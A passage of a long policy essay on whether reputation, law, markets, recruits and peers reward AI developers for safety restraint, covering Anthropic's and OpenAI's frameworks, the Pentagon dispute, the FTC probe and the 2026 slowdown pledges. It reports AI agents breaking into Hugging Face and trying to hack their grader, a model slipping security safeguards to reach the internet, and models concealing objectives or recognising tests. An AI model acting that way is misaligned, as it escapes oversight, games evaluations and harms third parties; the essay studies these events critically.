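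Critics of the rewrite disagree about how much it conceded. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he also argues that the companies created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years, and that it might not have escalated if they had tried to turn their voluntary promises into law.

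Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly to keeping a promise that nobody expects the company to honour. But they also point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have provoked governments into acting. A report that the risk is unacceptably high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway.

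The second argument is stronger, at least for judging a developer's intentions. An insincere company would lose more from a pause than it could gain, but it could write a frank report without losing much. The reports are still valuable because they make outsiders more likely to notice something wrong. They would be more valuable if Anthropic had not kept control over the goals, the grading and most of the redactions.

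### What the companies paid for loosening

Neither company's reputation seems to have suffered much. OpenAI got some bad press in April 2025, but its users had no obvious reason to care about a conditional clause in a technical policy. Anthropic's reputation suffered more, because more people had believed it. Williams and Freund report that some of those people now trust its commitments less. That could matter among recruits, who know the details and have other offers. But Anthropic's overall score in the AI Safety Index barely changed, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days of the rewrite, after a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Public admiration for its stand in that dispute apparently outweighed any disappointment over the rewrite.

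There is little sign that rivals used either change against the company that made it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their own exceptions when Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic could have answered an attack from either by pointing to them. A developer that shames a rival into restoring its promise to pause also gets only a more careful rival and more pressure to make the same promise, whereas an Athenian who exposed a richer man escaped paying for a warship.

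The accidental breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than criticism did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power required, a considerable sacrifice because OpenAI is always short of it. But the Financial Times reported that week that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

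By September OpenAI was arguing for stricter conditions on training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for this documentation to be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies make. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to release, including close monitoring of models that only its own staff use. Companies can evidently tighten their frameworks as well as loosen them, though here it took a serious incident and a model near the highest danger threshold.

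### The problem of the laggards

Even if the leading companies are sincere, a race to the top can improve their safety practices without changing those of other developers. Meta was slow to follow Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and Mistral and DeepSeek still had none in mid-2026. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the industry's lowest standard matters more than its average.

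The escape clauses make this problem worse because they let one developer's weak standards affect everyone else's. The later policies made a competitor's recklessness a reason for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do less, which version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had not allowed. Anthropic now makes the critics' argument itself, saying that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

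Supporters of the race to the top can fairly reply that voluntary practice gives legislators something to copy, and a law can bind even a company that doesn't care what its peers think. Before 2023 nobody had much idea what a rule for catastrophic AI risk should require. The frameworks supplied a working model, and companies that already followed one could hardly claim that following one was impossible. Anthropic points to laws in California and New York and to the European code, all of which require developers to write frameworks for managing severe risks.

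The timing makes the reply less reassuring, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect. Legislators had required companies to write and publish a framework, which most leading companies had already agreed to do, but had not required them to pause. Williams and Freund note that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for strong regulation. In early 2026, they thought its efforts fell short of this.

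### How a promise becomes law

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but specifies little about what the framework must contain. A large developer is one that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with very large amounts of computing power. The law also forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general enforces these rules.

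Under the new law, a company that quietly ignores its own policy can be accused of breaking a statute. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. A year earlier, the dispute would have been only about OpenAI's reputation.

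But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains its reasons, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy. Senate Bill 53 therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it first. A public withdrawal at least gives employees, journalists and officials a chance to object.

Both leading developers have also separated their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework continues to cover practices that go further. The separation is sensible because the laws and the companies define catastrophic risk differently. It may also prevent prosecutors from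 enforcing the more ambitious promises.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulation, and Congress could override both the New York and California laws.

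The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and may have to show compliance another way.

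The code deals with laggards better than reputation can, though not perfectly. Signatories generally have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only when doing so helps reduce risk, so a company such as Mistral can satisfy regulators while telling the public very little. Developers of smaller models may be exempt from the strictest European and American rules.

### The law against deceptive statements

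American consumer law can apply to AI developers' promises even if no law required them to make those promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking them, including a charge that it had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code.

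Google had to pay in that case because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier one. For a first deception, the agency can usually get an order about future conduct but not a fine. The agency would also have to show that a developer's safety promise mattered to consumers. That is easier for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children than for a claim about how a company tests models it never sells. Investors have separate protection under securities law, which became more relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public.

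In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation had begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

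A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone lied. Even so, the investigation makes false safety claims riskier for every developer and gives investigators access to internal records that people who compile scorecards can't get. It also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer goals to commitments, because a statement like "we aim to lead the industry" can almost never turn out to be false, unlike "we will pause." Companies that disclose their own accidents also give the FTC evidence, so if the agency concentrated on them, other companies would learn to disclose less.

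## Who rewards restraint: investors, customers, recruits and peers

Companies that break the law may pay fines, but they can lose much more if the people they deal with stop trusting them. Economists have used share prices to estimate this loss, and it is very large when a company deceives its investors but close to zero when it pollutes a river. The worst risks of AI are more like pollution than like deceiving investors.

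### What misconduct does to a share price

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms that American authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Studies like theirs separate the damage to a company's reputation from its other losses in four steps:

1. The researchers find the day on which news of the misconduct first reached investors.
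2. They compare the share price after the news with the price they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference shows what the news cost shareholders.
3. They subtract fines, settlements and other legal costs. If false accounts had inflated the share price, they subtract that inflation too.
4. They treat whatever is left as lost reputation, meaning the profit that investors expect the company to lose as customers, suppliers and lenders leave or demand better terms.

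The 585 firms lost an average of 38% of their market value. A firm worth $1 billion would lose $380 million: about $93 million from correcting its inflated accounts, $33 million from legal penalties and $253 million from lost reputation. By these estimates, investors, customers and suppliers punished fraud over 7.5 times as heavily as the legal system did. Many people had concluded that fraud went almost unpunished because only 231 of the firms paid a fine or civil settlement.

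Since the reputational loss is whatever remains at the end, the estimate also includes anything else investors learned at the same time, such as that the managers were incompetent. But, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts, Karpoff and colleagues found bigger losses at firms that depend more on implicit contracts, the unwritten promises that a court can't enforce.

British data allow a cleaner measurement of reputational losses because regulators there make a single announcement that includes the penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* that these losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines.

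By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. The asset manager Mirova reports in a summary of the paper that it covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and that share values fell by an average of 1.69% on the first news of an allegation. Reputation accounted for about a fifth of the losses, too little to distinguish from zero. Companies that later paid bigger fines lost more market value, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

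Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty, though attitudes to the environment might have changed since the original study. Fines had risen, but more slowly than the value of the companies paying them.

The most likely explanation is that fraud hurts people who do business with the company. A supplier who hears that a customer has falsified its accounts may demand cash in advance. But a factory that buys chemicals gets the same chemicals whether or not the manufacturer poisons a river, and the people who live downstream have no business to withdraw. Armour and colleagues tested this and found reputational losses only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. In an earlier version of the paper, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that fines for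 harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices, perhaps because investors had expected a bigger fine. The three economists concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should penalise harm to third parties much more heavily.

In the bond formula, this means that the chance of punishment, p, can be close to zero even for a breach that everybody sees.

### Which AI failures hurt customers

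Some AI failures hurt the customer first. A model might invent a legal precedent, leak a client's documents, delete a database or report that a program works when it doesn't. Customers notice such failures and can switch to a competitor, so developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent them.

Other failures mainly hurt people who never bought the product. A model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or a hacker shut down a hospital. A model that escapes its developer's control could break into other companies' computers. The pollution studies suggest that a developer would lose little business over such harm unless courts or regulators made it pay.

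A catastrophe would hurt customers too, but that gives each of them only a weak reason to choose a careful developer. A bank that gives up the best model for a safer company's second-best one bears all the disadvantages of switching, yet remains almost as exposed to whatever the careless company does, because everybody else is still buying from it. The bank's customers and competitors share the small reduction in risk without giving anything up.

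Governments can partly close this gap. If officials suspend a model because it endangers the public, its customers suddenly lose the product, as Anthropic's customers did when the US government froze the company's strongest models in June 2026. A business that fears such a freeze has a selfish reason to prefer a developer that officials trust, though officials may distrust a developer for being too careful.

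### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these quotations, and the dates of later events, from a court opinion.

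In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

The government went far beyond ending the contract. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

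OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the government's first moves. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics told Axios that the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. After several days of criticism from users and staff, Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add wording against domestic surveillance. Public disapproval therefore seems to have changed the text of a military contract within a week, though it did not persuade OpenAI to give up the contract.

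Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day. But the chart doesn't show how many of the new users were still using Claude a month later.

Later revenue figures suggest that model quality soon mattered more than admiration for Anthropic's stand. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a slowdown by the company's own standards and attributes it mainly to several Claude models that people disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, which are less likely than individuals to choose software as a political gesture. If admiration was still bringing in customers by the summer, it was not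 enough to make up for weaker models.

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

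On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon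 can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere.

Anthropic visibly kept a specific promise at considerable sacrifice. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Because it is suing, it has every reason to choose a high figure, but even a small fraction of that would exceed the value of the original contract. An insincere company would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is one of the best costly signals any AI developer has sent.

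The promise of "no mass surveillance" was also easy to understand. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but most of the people who downloaded Claude that week had probably never heard of that promise. Consumers are much more likely to reward a company for keeping a promise that fits in a headline than for keeping one whose conditions take several pages to explain.

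Hegseth's defenders also make the serious argument that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, is accountable to voters for how it fights wars. They add that a commander who relies on Claude needs to know it will not refuse an order mid-operation. A large customer might therefore regard a developer's restraint as a defect in the product, even if this argument is wrong in Anthropic's case.

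### Do buyers want aligned models?

If customers dislike models that lie to them, competition might improve alignment without developers promising anything. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks this has already happened. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better tools for aligning them.

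His main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. One AI model holds realistic conversations with another to test whether it will deceive, flatter or sabotage, and a third model scores the result. Developers can then repeatedly adjust a model to lower its score for bad behaviour, much as they would tune it to write better code. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

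Rinehart borrows a broader argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people learn how to be safe mostly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If so, a developer that stops building also stops learning how to be safe. The argument works well for mistakes that people survive and can trace to a cause, but it is weaker for the catastrophes that the safety frameworks describe, because the first serious error might leave little opportunity to correct it.

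The commercial part of the argument is sound within limits. A programmer who asks for working code and gets a faked test result has bought a bad product and will tell colleagues. Developers that fix this problem gain customers, and that incentive is enough to explain much of the everyday work on alignment without reputational pressure.

Customers reward developers for models that serve them, and serving them can conflict with protecting everyone else. A hacker would prefer a model that never refuses, and so would some honest customers who find refusals annoying. The Pentagon, which had $200 million to spend, wanted fewer restrictions. Competition for such customers pushes developers to remove safeguards that protect people other than the customer.

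Safety is also hard to measure. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a better score might show only that it has become better at recognising tests. Customers are then even less likely than the developer to foresee a rare and dangerous failure.

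Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue in much more capable models, and that xAI is "a different story altogether". xAI faces the same customers and competition as the other developers, but its record suggests a company can stay in the market for years without making alignment a priority, at least if it has a wealthy owner.

### What recruits can change

Recruits and employees are scarce, and they can judge a developer better than customers can because they can see how it treats models it hasn't released. Amodei's account of the race to the top therefore relies heavily on new employees who tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic.

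Mowshowitz objects that candidates praise whatever they think will get them hired. This objection is weaker here because they speak to the rival after accepting Anthropic's offer. But they do so at the request of their new chief executive, so they may still be saying what an employer wants to hear. A rival would learn more from people who turned Anthropic down, or from people who took a pay cut to work somewhere more careful.

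Retention data fit Amodei's account but don't prove it. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. Yet Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its people without making safety so central to its recruiting. Anthropic's shares were also rising very quickly, which gave employees a financial reason to stay.

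These figures can't show whether rivals change their practices to compete for staff, which is the second half of the mechanism. Cases in which employees objected publicly are more useful for that.

The best evidence of employee power comes from Google. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. By then the industry was competing for military work, and no comparable employee protest followed.

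OpenAI has also faced several protests. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded his team and did not rebuild it. Also in May 2024, reporters revealed that departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI quickly released former employees from the restriction. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its work on robotics, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon, but the deal went ahead. In these cases OpenAI conceded where it had little to lose, but did not change its research priorities or give up its largest new government customer.

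Employees can also use their power against restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The dispute was about more than safety, and many employees believed that the board had behaved badly. They also expected to sell some of their shares soon, at a price that depended on the company's survival. No other audience has forced an AI developer to reverse so important a decision so fast, and the employees used that power against the only body that could overrule the chief executive.

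Amodei's mechanism therefore depends on what talented people want. Competition for recruits will spread safety practices if recruits care most about safety, but companies will compete on hardware or the value of their shares if recruits care more about those. Most of the pay at these companies comes in stock, so their employees increasingly share investors' financial interests.

### The mathematicians' declaration

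Scientific peers can offer a purer kind of prestige, since they usually have no money at stake. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, called for a change. They said AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians are really after.

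Less than four weeks later, on October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. One was an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used calculations in computing, in slightly fewer steps than the method experts had relied on for decades. On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a famous conjecture about quantum computing.

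The October release is weak evidence of defiance, because OpenAI must have been working on hundreds of results well before the declaration appeared. By late November it had had more than ten weeks to reconsider, but it had evidently not stopped, and it still chose problems the field had long tried to solve.

The companies have a good defence. A faster algorithm is useful no matter who found it or why, and mathematicians are free to study the proofs until they understand them. The computer program Lean checked some of the proofs, so the companies also met their critics' usual standard for correctness, although the medallists had not complained about correctness.

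The companies could ignore the complaint because other audiences admired the results. A solved problem shows investors, recruits and officials how capable a model is, and they can tell the solution is important because experts had failed to find one. Mathematicians gave these problems their prestige, but a company can use that prestige to impress everyone else even while mathematicians disapprove.

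The medallists also had little power to enforce their disapproval. Mathematicians who use AI in their research will find it hard to shun the companies that make it, and younger ones who hope to work at those companies have a reason to keep quiet.

The case is an imperfect guide to how companies would respond to safety warnings, because the medallists were defending the culture of their subject. A warning from equally respected scientists that a particular model might kill people would presumably have more effect. But the companies disregarded some of the most prestigious people in science without losing anything they badly needed, even though complying would only have meant choosing different problems or publishing more slowly.

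### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to tell potential shareholders how it views its own restraint when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety partly as the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated mission, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

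EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that in the same documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures, such as delaying a new model's training by more than a month, might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections.

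Not every such warning can be taken at face value, because companies list risks in a prospectus largely so that shareholders can't later sue them for concealing one. Anthropic's list filled about 94 of roughly 300 pages. But companies also face legal danger if they mislead investors, so a specific claim, such as the length of a delay, is more credible in a prospectus than in a blog post.

Besides warning investors of existential risks, Anthropic told them that an AI catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Fines would then be a weaker discipline, because a company can't pay more than it has. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing said little about the risks to everybody else. That is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, but the omission leaves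 out the same people whom stock markets ignored in the pollution studies.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. By his reading, it told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. It also said it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Those statements are consistent with its rewritten safety policy, and they suggest that the company expected a strong promise of restraint to put off more investors than it attracted.

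Before the documents appeared, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the company's public benefit status could cause some investors to discount the stock. Investors paid about 40% more per share than in the last private sale. They were also buying into one of the fastest-growing companies in history, so the price doesn't show that they valued caution. But it suggests that a developer can warn of human extinction, admit to a costly delay, fight the Pentagon and still raise as much money as it wants.

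Investors will have limited power to punish restraint after the sale. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and the trust chooses most of the directors. Shareholders who want faster releases or more caution can sell their shares but can't easily replace the management. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if employees support them, so the arrangement relies heavily on the judgment of people who own a lot of stock.

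In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. When it filed for its IPO, it had about $131 billion on hand, enough to survive a long delay, but it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can do only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep it after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation as a public company.

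## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

In the second half of 2026, the heads of rival AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their own work. Slowing down puts a developer at a greater disadvantage than keeping any other safety promise, so these months are a good test of how much the companies would give up, and why.

### From the Hugging Face breach to September 12

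The sequence began that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described a "swarm" of agents that attacked computers unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading its work. The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

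In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the breach. According to company emails, executives had asked for faster testing. Customers and scorecard compilers could not see any of this at the time.

On July 28, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, because each faced "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

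Signing required little sacrifice, since the request was addressed to the government and many people could sign alongside their own bosses. But the letter may still have mattered. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. People at each company would know that people at the others shared their worry, and that the others knew this too. An executive who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet for fear of looking weak, and speaking up was safer once senior people at several rivals had signed the same statement.

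OpenAI acted before any chief executive called for a general slowdown. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) also reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning.

The subject reached a much wider public in the second week of September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned of the threat AI poses to humanity. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as not necessarily a direct response to his resignation. But Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for caution, so a public resignation over safety probably hurt it more than it would have hurt a company without that reputation.

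Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. According to Berkowitz, Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed "working through".

None of these endorsements committed anyone to a particular speed. Musk was also praising a customer, since Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from him. Altman made a more definite concession in an interview released that day, saying OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

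Critics suspected a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, publicly challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour one's company. The challenge was a fair test of sincerity, and it made doing nothing more embarrassing. But Sacks also argued that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up,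 so a company that met his challenge was unlikely to win his praise. A company has little reputational reason to act if an audience will criticise it whatever it does.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Under its four points, companies are to:

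- monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models
- give oversight staff enough authority to stop models hacking into computer systems
- have outsiders assess their safety practices
- have an independent committee of the board review reports on their controls

None of these points limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the White House announced no way of enforcing them. Trump called the document "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, though courts can enforce a constitution. Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which had already begun investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

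Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation but listed questions it left open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, the companies sacrificed nothing by signing, so their signatures don't help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one.

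Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race could reduce the danger. The accord may even have made regulation less likely in the short term, which is close to what Bebchuk and Tallarita feared from the chief executives' 2019 promise. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball calls the accord a stopgap until there is such legislation.

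Still, some of the accord is easy to check. The companies are due to hire auditors by December 31, and outsiders will soon know whether they have. Most of the Seoul signatories published a document by their deadline, so most of these companies will probably hire auditors on time. A company that then ignores its auditor's findings faces no penalty.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It did so because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

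OpenAI's eleven-day pause lasted about 3% of a year, a real loss for a company in a close race. But even a careless company that had just lost control of a model would have had good reason to stop and fix the problem, if only to avoid a second scandal. The pause is therefore better evidence of how serious the incident was than of how much OpenAI would sacrifice without one. Outsiders also rely largely on OpenAI for the dates, although employees could contradict a false account and federal investigators have subpoenaed records of its safety incidents.

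Anthropic's delay is more informative because, according to Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, until at least January.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI progress, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, or about 3 if progress is now nearly twice as fast. Anthropic probably lost less, since its staff could keep improving existing models and planning the next one. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property. Outsiders can't see when a training run begins, but Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false claim would be risky.

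The delay also departed from Anthropic's earlier position. In June, Tom's Hardware reported, the company said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who was ahead. By November it was delaying a major training run alone. Perhaps it changed course because Amodei had become more worried, as he said in September. Or Anthropic may have judged that it could delay for six weeks without losing its place, in which case the delay fit its reasoning in June and doesn't show that it would accept a longer one.

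Amodei's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones requires less of the company. He presented it as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

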